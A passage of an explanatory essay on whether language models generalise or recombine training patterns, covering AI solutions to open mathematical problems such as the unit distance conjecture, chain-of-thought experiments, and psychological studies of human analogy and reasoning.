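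A high score also doesn't show which patterns a model relied on. Quanta Magazine describes a study by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models solved visual puzzles designed to test abstraction but often used "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Only puzzles on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers can show which one a model used, as with the two addition tables in the first section. The altered riddles meet this condition because the usual answer is wrong.

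ARC-AGI-3 has no familiar versions of its environments for comparison, so it can't show whether the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems has narrowed or whether models have simply improved at both. The chess test could measure that gap in a newer model if the researchers let the model reason at length and matched the positions for how often the player is in check.

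## Whether solutions to open mathematical problems can be recombination

In the tests described so far, the testers knew the right answers or had a way to compute them. An open mathematical problem has no known solution, so a model that solves one can't be reciting the answer. It could still have assembled the solution from published parts. If so, even a famous result would be consistent with the third step of the sceptical argument, that a correct answer shows nothing in the model beyond patterns from the data.

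### Three kinds of new idea

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. One combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Descartes did when he used algebra to describe curves. Another explores the possibilities that existing rules allow, as in the search for a prime number larger than any known. The third changes the rules to allow ideas that the old ones excluded. Mathematicians did this when they accepted a number whose square is −1.

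Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA*, turned this distinction into three kinds of mathematics test in 2025. They wrote 40 templates that generate problems, and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7 billion weights, on 1,000 problems at a time. They then tested it on new problems of three kinds:

- **Exploration:** harder problems of the type it had practised, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one.
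- **Combination:** problems that need two skills it had practised separately. One group required both finding common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials.
- **Transformation:** problems that look familiar but defeat the practised method. In training, the model might count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. The test might ask for the number of *n*-letter words when there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases is hopeless here, but there are 3^*n* words altogether and only three of them use one letter *n* times, so the answer is 3^*n* − 3.

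The model did best at exploration. Its accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 30 per cent to 91 per cent at the practised difficulty and to 83 per cent on harder puzzles, though gains in other fields were often much smaller. In combination, training improved the separate skills (from 13 to 69 per cent for one geometry skill), but accuracy on problems that needed both skills usually rose by less than six percentage points. In transformation, accuracy often stayed at zero, and the one clear gain of ten points came from test problems simple enough for the old method.

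On one group of transformation problems about matrix rank, the model had scored 70 per cent before this training, and the training lowered its score by 30 points. It evidently had a suitable method already and used it less after practising another one. So a low score on these tests doesn't prove that a model lacks the necessary idea. The tests also require less than Boden's third category does, because a model could pass by switching from one known method to another, such as the standard technique of counting everything and subtracting the exceptions.

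Sun and colleagues also tested four larger models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, but only to see how accuracy fell as problems got harder. Their results on combination and transformation come from small models with little training, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that have since solved open problems.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among *n* points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Points placed one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n*.

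A grid can do better if you count a longer distance and then shrink the whole grid. A point with whole-number coordinates has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If you shrink the grid by a factor of five, those twelve neighbours are one unit away, and the total is about 6*n* pairs. With a distance of √325 there are 24 neighbours and about 12*n* pairs. Erdős showed that this method gives roughly

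*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In other words, for any fixed δ above zero, every large enough set of points has fewer than *n*^(1+δ) such pairs.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements of *n* points, for arbitrarily large *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014, which is small but doesn't shrink as *n* grows.

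Sawin was one of nine mathematicians who examined the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simplified version and a comment from each of them. The proof starts from Erdős's grid. If you write the point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, the grid becomes a number system with its own arithmetic. The proof replaces it with larger systems, called number fields, in which each number has *f* coordinates, each a point in a plane. It selects the numbers that are not too large in any coordinate, then keeps one coordinate of each, giving a set of points in a single plane. Two of these points are one unit apart whenever their numbers differ by a number of size 1, so the proof needs systems with very many numbers of size 1.

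The improvement comes from letting *f* grow. Suppose, in round figures, that a system with *f* coordinates gives at most 10^(6*f*) points, and that each point has on average at least 2^*f* neighbours at distance 1. Since 2 is about (10^6)^0.05, a set of *N* points has at least about *N*^0.05 neighbours per point. The exponent stays at 0.05 however large *f* becomes. In Erdős's construction *f* is always 1, and the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of *N*.

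Most of the parts were already in the literature. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of suitable number fields, and other researchers had used such sequences to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. The method for finding numbers of size 1 resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new step, according to Alon and colleagues, was to let the number of coordinates grow without limit. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, describes this as a reversal, because Erdős kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system.

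Sawin explains why people could have missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so the choice of system doesn't seem to matter. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields with a limited number of coordinates. He had thought of letting that number grow, but found the idea "very scary" because there were so many other choices to make at the same time.

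So the model combined known techniques in a way nobody had published, which is recombination as defined here. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, seems to agree that the techniques were known. He told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". In Boden's terms, the result looks like combination and exploration. Whether it also changed the rules depends partly on who describes it. A geometer who had only considered grids might say it did, but number theorists are used to fixing the primes and varying the field.

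### How much recombination a proof needs

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits of information and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possible ones. Ten bits of hints correspond to about a thousand possibilities and thirty bits to about a billion. Gowers would also count a surprising hint as longer than its number of bits.

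For the unit distance proof, Gowers's hints are to look for a counterexample, to generalise the standard construction, and to try number fields of increasing degree (with more and more coordinates) while keeping the primes small. He thinks the hints are fairly short in total, even allowing for how surprising the first one is, given that most experts believed the conjecture. He guesses that the proof Larry Guth and Nets Katz found for a closely related problem would need considerably longer hints. He describes all this as speculation, and nobody has calculated the lengths. The idea is still useful because it makes recombination a matter of degree. One proof can be much harder to find than another even when both consist entirely of known parts.

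Other comments in Alon and colleagues also suggest that the model benefited from broad knowledge and persistence. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, says a person would have needed time, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith in exotic number systems, and a good knowledge of an area that few geometers study. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if asked to look for one. These comments don't make the result trivial. Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas", and Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

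According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, researchers adapted the proof's main technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture. A new combination can therefore become part of later ones.

### Sixty-eight problems with a fixed budget

OpenAI found the unit distance proof while running its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and a single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Adamczewski and Bloom set out to measure this in *FrontierMath Erdős*, for the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were still open in August 2026. He judged that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model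 had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions that the unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

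Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget. The table covers every completed attempt on the conjectures Astra solved and the repeated attempts on 56 it didn't solve.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74, on infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126, on the prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 |
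| 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548, on the trees that a dense graph must contain | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571, on how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 |

Erdős made the first conjecture on Bloom's list in 1931. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

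Since nobody had published solutions to any of these conjectures, Astra can't have memorised them. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom also found three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of conjecture 74, and three among its four proofs of conjecture 126. A model recalling one stored argument would be unlikely to produce such different arguments. However, they warn that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing ideas, and that experts will need time to judge how much is new in these.

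Three of the five results are proofs, and Gowers had expected a proof to need a major new idea. When he first heard about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. By September a model had proved three conjectures that Bloom considered difficult. Either such proofs don't always need a major new idea, or the model produced one, and nobody can tell which until mathematicians have understood the arguments.

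The count has risen since. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or machines as of 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The solutions didn't have to stay within Epoch's budget, so they are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds.

### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents an internal system's proof that such a flow can lose its smoothness, along with a version of the proof in Lean.

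Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had already spent almost a year on the problem, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They reported a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI wrote that it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and then set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents reached their solution on 5 September, after about 88 hours. Willison (2026) quotes both groups' accounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

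Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about his work had reached the company. He asked whether the model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. By his account, OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but it did not answer the question about training. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations about the proof's origins.

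The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, which makes this case less useful than the unit distance problem for judging how far recombination can go. If the drafts had influenced the model, key parts of the solution would have been in its data. Even if they hadn't, the rumour was a hint in Gowers's sense, because it suggested that the problem was within reach.

On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version of the proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the machine-checked result probably stands, but mathematicians still have to check the written argument.

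On the same day, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by its models. It withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error in one had undermined two others. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI has formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 (about 42 per cent) in Lean. The others depend on human checking, which will take a long time. On 26 October the company claimed three more major results. One concerns another Millennium problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. As of early November, OpenAI had not released that 1,147-page proof.

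### Three explanations

Kambhampati attributes such successes to the approximate retrieval described earlier. He told Quanta Magazine that it lies "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On his account, the chain of thought works like mumbling to jog your memory. The words don't have to describe a line of reasoning, as long as they make the model more likely to produce something useful next. Bubeck takes the opposite view of the unit distance proof. He says the model reasons as a person would, and that anyone can see this by reading its chain of thought.

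A third explanation is that the models make many attempts and something weeds out the failures. Suppose that one attempt has a probability *p* of producing a correct proof. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model has a *p* = 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that all *n* = 3,000 attempts fail is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent, so it has about a 95 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once. On average, three of the 3,000 attempts are correct proofs, and a person or a program such as Lean has to find them among the other 2,997.

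Repeated attempts help less if they share a blind spot. Suppose that *p* is 0.002 for half of a set of problems and zero for the other half. The average is still 0.001, but 3,000 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of them. Shared blind spots are a real possibility. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who used several models to check each other's proofs, says that the models' errors are not independent.

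Repetition also can't explain why *p* is as high as it is. Random typing would not produce an 18-page proof in any realistic number of attempts. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, its output must already be very strongly biased towards correct arguments, and either Kambhampati's account or Bubeck's could explain why. The third explanation can therefore be true alongside either one. Kambhampati himself says that many AI systems work partly because ordinary software checks their output.

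Astra seems to solve a few of the problems quite reliably, a few sometimes and many almost never, so its results don't look like luck spread evenly over many attempts. If its chance of solving conjecture 74 had been one in 1,000 per attempt, the odds against six successes in six attempts would have been 10^18 to 1. Astra failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, where a uniform success rate of even 1.7 per cent would have given it a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

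But each successful attempt took between 5 and 84 hours, long enough for the model to try and discard many ideas. Much of the repetition may therefore happen within an attempt. The unit distance proof may be an example. Shankar, who read about the model's chain of thought as well as its proof, reports that the model moved quickly through a vast range of ideas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. Bubeck says the model did this without Lean.

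### Experiments on the chain of thought

Kambhampati's view draws support from experiments on the text that models write before they answer, which Quanta Magazine describes:

- In 2025 his own group replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Even a model that had trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct solution.
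- In 2024 researchers at New York University showed that a string of dots could do the job of a readable chain of thought.
- In 2025 researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied leading open reasoning models on mathematical questions. Between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and removing half of the steps barely lowered accuracy.

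Given these results, we can't assume that a chain of thought records how the model reached its answer. The traced example of 36 + 59 showed a similar problem, since the model described carrying a 1 but had not done so. But the experiments don't all favour retrieval. Dots contain nothing that could prompt recall. They probably help because the network performs another round of calculation for every token, whatever the token is, and that calculation could be an orderly procedure that leaves no readable trace.

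A step can also have little effect because it is redundant. If a model adds 47 and 85 by columns and then checks the sum by another method, you can delete either calculation and the answer will still be 132, but that doesn't mean neither contributed. And if up to 60 per cent of the steps had almost no effect, the remaining 40 per cent or more did have one, and could include steps that connect facts which never occurred together in training, as in the rain and bridge example.

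It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the models that solve open problems. Everyone Quanta interviewed accepted that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest commercial ones.

Mathematical proofs raise a further difficulty for Kambhampati. In experiments like these, a model can write nonsense and then give a correct answer because the answer is separate from the steps, but a proof consists of its steps. Whatever the model wrote beforehand, the final text of the unit distance proof had to be a valid argument throughout, and nobody had published that argument. Retrieving text that merely resembles reasoning would rarely produce this. Kambhampati can reply that training on checked answers makes models good at combining steps that turn out to be valid. But the more reliably they do so on unfamiliar problems, the harder it is to distinguish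 his account from the claim that they have learned general methods of proof.

### Evidence that could separate them

The published chain of thought for the unit distance proof can't show which of these accounts is right. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI released only a "rewritten summary", which two experts produced with the help of Codex, and that the company has not made its models' raw chains of thought public since 2024. A summary tends to leave out the false starts and idle steps that the experiments above measure, and it may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Because it doesn't contain the model's exact words, nobody can change one step, rerun the model from there and see whether the proof changes.

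With the full text and access to the model, researchers could replace the step that introduces number fields of growing degree with an equally technical passage on a related subject. If the model works through its written steps, it should then usually fail or have to rediscover the idea. If the text only helps it recall what it already learned, the replacement should often work about as well. Epoch AI publishes transcripts of some of its own attempts, including the code the model ran, and these are more informative than a summary. But for a commercial model, they presumably include only the reasoning that the company chooses to reveal.

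To assess the role of repetition, researchers need to know how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They cite one project that did report its failures. Its proof-searching system tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in one public Lean collection and resolved nine. OpenAI says it measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but it did those runs after it had the proof.

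As another test, researchers could give a model the successful unit distance proof and ask it to extend the method to related problems. Sawin explains why the method runs into serious obstacles on two of these, the number of distinct distances among *n* points and unit distances in three dimensions. A model that was following the mathematics should find the obstacles, while one that was mostly imitating the shape of the proof should tend to write a similar argument with a false step. Because Sawin has now published his explanation, the test would need a model that finished training before May 2026, or new related problems whose obstacles nobody has described in print.

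## How people generalise from experience

The objection to the sceptical argument is that people also solve new problems with patterns they learned from examples. The Scottish philosopher David Hume expressed a version of this idea in his first *Enquiry* (1748). He wrote that the imagination seems to have no limits, but that it only compounds, transposes, augments or diminishes the materials that experience supplies. We imagine a golden mountain by joining the idea of gold to the idea of a mountain, and a virtuous horse by giving virtue, which we know from our own feelings, to a familiar animal.

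As evidence that ideas come from experience, Hume pointed out that a blind man has no notion of colours. He challenged his opponents to name an exception, then gave one himself. Suppose someone has seen every shade of blue except one. If you lay out the other shades from dark to light, the person will notice a gap, and Hume thought the person could imagine the missing shade. That is interpolation, in the terms used here. Hume considered the case too unusual to change his general rule, although learners routinely fill gaps between known cases.

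As psychology, the claim has two weaknesses. It describes the materials of thought, but doesn't predict which of the many possible combinations a person will try or explain how they recognise a useful one. It is also hard to refute, because "augmenting" covers so much. Hume derived even the idea of God from people's own wisdom and goodness, increased without limit. But he thought that tracing people's ideas to experience left open what they could do with them. In the same book, he held that people can discover the truths of geometry by thought alone, whether or not a perfect circle exists anywhere.

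### Using one case to solve another

Psychologists have since tested how people use earlier cases when solving new problems. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

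Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups, which converge on the fortress along different roads. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the small groups to the weak rays.

The table shows how many students proposed converging rays. The hint said only that an earlier story might help, not how.

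| What the students had | Proposed converging rays | Students |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 8% | 50 |
| The story in front of them, with a hint | 76% | 47 |
| The story and two irrelevant ones, memorised, no hint | 20% | 15 |
| The same three stories, memorised, with a hint | 92% | 12 |
| The story alone, memorised, no hint | 41% | 17 |
| The same 17 students after a hint | 76% | 17 |

Most students could use the general's solution, but many didn't think of it. Forgetting doesn't explain this, because among students who memorised three stories, those given no hint remembered the relevant story about as well as those given one. The groups were small and every experiment used the same tumour problem, so the percentages are rough. But the effect of the hint was large, and Bauernschmidt later found it again in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

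A familiar case could also mislead people. In another experiment, students first suggested their own ways to capture the fortress. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another, 10 later suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That doesn't work, because the healthy tissue receives as much radiation as the tumour. The instructions asked for every idea, including ones the students later rejected, so some students may have seen the flaw. Reading the general's solution also seemed to narrow people's thinking. Students who had the story in front of them made 1.2 other proposals on average, compared with 2.1 for students who had no story.

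To apply the soldiers solution to the rays problem, a student needs an abstraction, roughly "divide the force and let the parts meet at the target". The students could form one from just one example, but often only when somebody pointed them to it. The small model studied by He and colleagues had a similar weakness when the task it had been trained on was presented as a story about appointments.

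### What people count as similar

If people solve problems by recalling similar cases, a lot depends on what they count as similar. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics.

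The undergraduates mostly sorted the problems by the objects in them. All eight grouped together two problems about rotating disks, and seven grouped together two about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students mostly sorted by physical law. Six of them grouped together two problems that look nothing alike but can both be solved using the conservation of energy. Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average and sorted the problems almost the same way a second time, so the undergraduates weren't sorting at random.

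The researchers then wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. A student who had taken one mechanics course labelled two of them "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although the solutions mainly required conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted 19 of the 20 by the law the researchers intended, after spending considerable time on how to solve them.

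Later work makes the contrast between experts and novices less sharp. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mainly on the underlying principles, but superficial similarities still clearly harmed their judgements. Novices relied mainly on surface features but could use principles. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three large classes and found a much wider spread among students than the 1981 study had suggested. Expertise seems to consist partly of abstractions that leave out more of a problem's surface details, but those details still influence experts.

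### The same logic with different subjects

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a test of logical reasoning called the selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is A and 7, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, often by choosing the 4 and leaving out the 7.

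Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes a version of the Wason selection task in which the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Suppose the cards read "beer", "cola", "25" and "16". You have to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, and most people find this much easier than the abstract version. This is a content effect, a change in accuracy that comes from the subject matter when the logical form stays the same.

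In *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, Cheng and Holyoak concluded that people typically reason with sets of rules they have learned for types of situation, such as having to meet a condition before doing something. They found that presenting a rule as a matter of permission helped even people with no experience of the particular situation. People also did better with a rule about permission in the abstract than with a concrete but arbitrary rule. Cheng and Holyoak therefore argued that people don't typically rely on purely logical rules or on memories of specific events, such as someone having to prove their age. A permission schema can apply to subjects as different as alcohol and passports, but it doesn't cover rules unrelated to permission.

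However, the two versions may differ in more than subject matter. In the letters and numbers version, participants test whether a rule is true, while in the drinking version they take the rule as given and check who might be breaking it. If that changes the logical task, part of the improvement isn't strictly a content effect.

### Rules that apply to any subject

People may also use fully general rules. *The case for rules in reasoning* (Smith, Langston and Nisbett, 1992) proposed eight criteria for deciding whether they do. One is that someone who follows an abstract rule should be as accurate with unfamiliar material as with familiar material.

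Modus ponens is a good test case. Evans's *Deductive Reasoning* defines it as the rule that "if x then y" together with x allows you to conclude y. For example, if it rains, the match is off, and it is raining, so the match is off. Suppose instead that if the gostak is awake, the doshes hide, and that the gostak is awake. You can conclude that the doshes are hiding without knowing what a gostak or a dosh is. Smith and colleagues argue that there is substantial evidence that people use modus ponens and several other general rules.

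The same people may fail the criterion for a different rule. In the selection task, choosing the 7 requires reasoning backwards, from the absence of an even number to the absence of a vowel, and people do this much less reliably when the cards show letters and numbers than when they describe drinkers. Whether people use abstract rules therefore has to be answered separately for each rule. The same is true of models, and the result can also depend on how unfamiliar the material is, as it did with GPT-5's chess moves.

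Equal accuracy isn't conclusive either. If-then sentences are so common that a person might recognise the form of the gostak argument from thousands of others. (Whether that would differ from following a rule is a question for the next section.) And people who know a rule don't always follow it. Studdiford and Lupyan cite an experiment in which people could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones but often mistook 798 for odd. Many of those who got it right still said that 798 was "less even" than 400.

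People can also move from cases to rules. According to Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), learners start by adapting a worked example to the current problem, but with practice they develop general rules and stop consulting the example. The modular addition network changed in a somewhat similar way when its general circuit replaced the stored answers. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett studied whether graduate training in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry changes how people reason about everyday events. They found large effects from psychology and medicine, which are hard to explain if abstract rules play no part in everyday reasoning.

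### People and models on everyday problems

Studdiford and Lupyan gave people and language models the same problems about ordinary events. They recruited 162 people online in January 2025 and excluded 20 who failed attention checks or answered too fast. The remaining 142 each answered 55 of the 433 problems, choosing between two options. In one problem, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and participants choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove.

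People gave the intended answer 71 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers also tested 46 models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent. The model whose answers best fitted people's, a 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4, scored only 61 per cent.

Small changes to a problem affected how often people got it right. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. People got compass problems like this right 64 per cent of the time when the landmark was distant, and 58 per cent when it was nearby, such as a painting. They were right 92 per cent of the time when an action changed an object's state but 79 per cent when it didn't, since they tended to expect an effect where there was none. They also had trouble using the same knowledge in both directions. When told that the soup got colder and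 asked where it had been, people usually chose the table, but they often failed to predict that soup left on the table would get colder.

The models made mistakes similar to people's. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, the correlation between people's accuracy and Gemma's preference for the right answer was 0.89. Agreement on individual problems within a topic was only moderate.

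Careless guessing doesn't explain people's errors. A second group retried the problems they had got wrong. Getting a problem wrong once raised the odds of getting it wrong again by a factor of about 3.8, and some people wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

In a further test, the researchers changed only the object. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people said that the coffee would get colder. When it was stew, fewer than 1 per cent did. The others may not all have made an error. A reader may assume that the writer mentioned the stove for a reason and imagine Ali heating the stew on it, which is a different reading of the story rather than a mistake in reasoning. The compass problems are harder to explain in this way, because turning around can't change the compass direction from Ali to a painting.

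### Which parts of the model produced the match

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the attention heads that made the models' answers resemble people's, although they often call these heads neurons. They could do this only with models whose weights are public.

For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the relation and therefore the right answer, such as by putting the painting south of Ali. Three other versions changed only an irrelevant detail, such as by replacing the painting with a mountain. They then swapped in one head's activity from an altered version, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done with arithmetic, and measured how far the answer shifted. A head was content-sensitive if changing the irrelevant detail shifted the answer more, and abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation did.

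The models contained heads of both kinds. When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off Gemma's most content-sensitive heads, its answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The content-sensitive heads also mattered most when they combined results from 15 models. They conclude that models answer in human-like ways because they match patterns.

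The experiment is good evidence that the content-sensitive heads matter, but their role may be less specific than it suggests. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off could disrupt much of the later processing. The random heads used for comparison could come from any layer, and removing them reduced the models' accuracy less. General damage to the models could therefore explain part of the lost resemblance. But even with no heads switched off, the activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy better than that of the abstraction-sensitive heads, which general damage can't explain.

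The researchers couldn't do the same experiment on people, so the conclusion that people use a similar mechanism rests on people and models making similar errors, which can have different causes. A pupil who always forgets to carry writes 122 for 47 + 85. A machine that has stored the pupil's homework also gives 122, but without doing any arithmetic. Models train on text by people, and could pick up people's habitual assumptions without working as people do. Studdiford and Lupyan did rule out two simple versions of this explanation. The models' answers still helped to predict people's accuracy after the researchers accounted for how common the word sequences were and how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an older model.

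The most accurate models matched people less closely, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't inspect how these models work, but they speculate that better training after pretraining taught the models to form abstractions that suit the task. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1, still resembled people in that it wrote more before answering the problems they found harder. In other tests, models and people made different errors. On the altered riddles, for example, models looked for a trick, while people mostly answered correctly.

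### How the experience differs

People and models reach these problems with very different experience. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day will have encountered about 130 million words by the age of 18. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words, which is about 200,000 times as much. Estimates of people's exposure to language vary several-fold, but even the highest plausible figure is far below the amount used to train Qwen3.

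The more text a learner has seen, the more likely it is that some of it closely resembles a given problem. Models see far more text than people do, so if a person and a model both solve an unusual problem, the person has probably generalised further from the nearest familiar case.

People also see, hear and touch things. A common estimate is that the eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, or about 4 × 10^15 bits over 18 years of waking life. Qwen3's training text amounts to about 10^15 bits, at four characters per token and eight bits per character. By this measure the person has received more data than the model. But each moment of vision is mostly like the last, so the useful information is far smaller. People who have been blind from birth also learn to reason, so reasoning can't depend on large amounts of visual data.

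People are often better than neural networks at learning from a few examples. Lake and Baroni's network needed practice on many miniature languages to match people who had seen only a few examples. However, those people were adults who already spoke at least one language, so it may be fairer to compare them with a pretrained model.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe such a case. *The Gostak* is a text-based computer game from 2001 in which players work out the meanings of invented words from what happens when they use them. Players have compiled dictionaries that may have been in the training data, but models without web access couldn't define the words at first. After playing for a while, they reached roughly correct meanings. So a trained model can learn from limited experience too, at least when the new material has the structure of ordinary English.

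People can check their ideas by perceiving and acting. Hume argued that nobody could work out from water's appearance that it would suffocate them, because people learn causes and effects only from experience. A model can learn that fact from text, but only because somebody else had the experience. Someone who isn't sure whether a painting is still to the north can turn around and look. Yet people still get some of the written compass problems wrong, despite a lifetime of moving around. Some models now also learn from the effects of their own actions, as in the ARC-AGI-3 environments, so the difference between people and models is smaller than it was.

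People may also be better at noticing that a method doesn't fit. Studdiford and Lupyan say that people can step back and recognise their mistakes on problems like these, but they don't measure how often this happens, and people often repeated their mistakes in the retest. Gick and Holyoak recorded one student who considered giving the patient many weak doses, but doubted it because the problem stated that weak rays don't affect the tumour. The student thought of converging rays only after the experimenter mentioned the story. Sun and colleagues' small models often failed completely when a method they had practised didn't work on a familiar-looking problem, but those tests didn't include people. The human advantage is plausible, but none of these studies gave people and current models the same test of this ability.

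### "People do it too"

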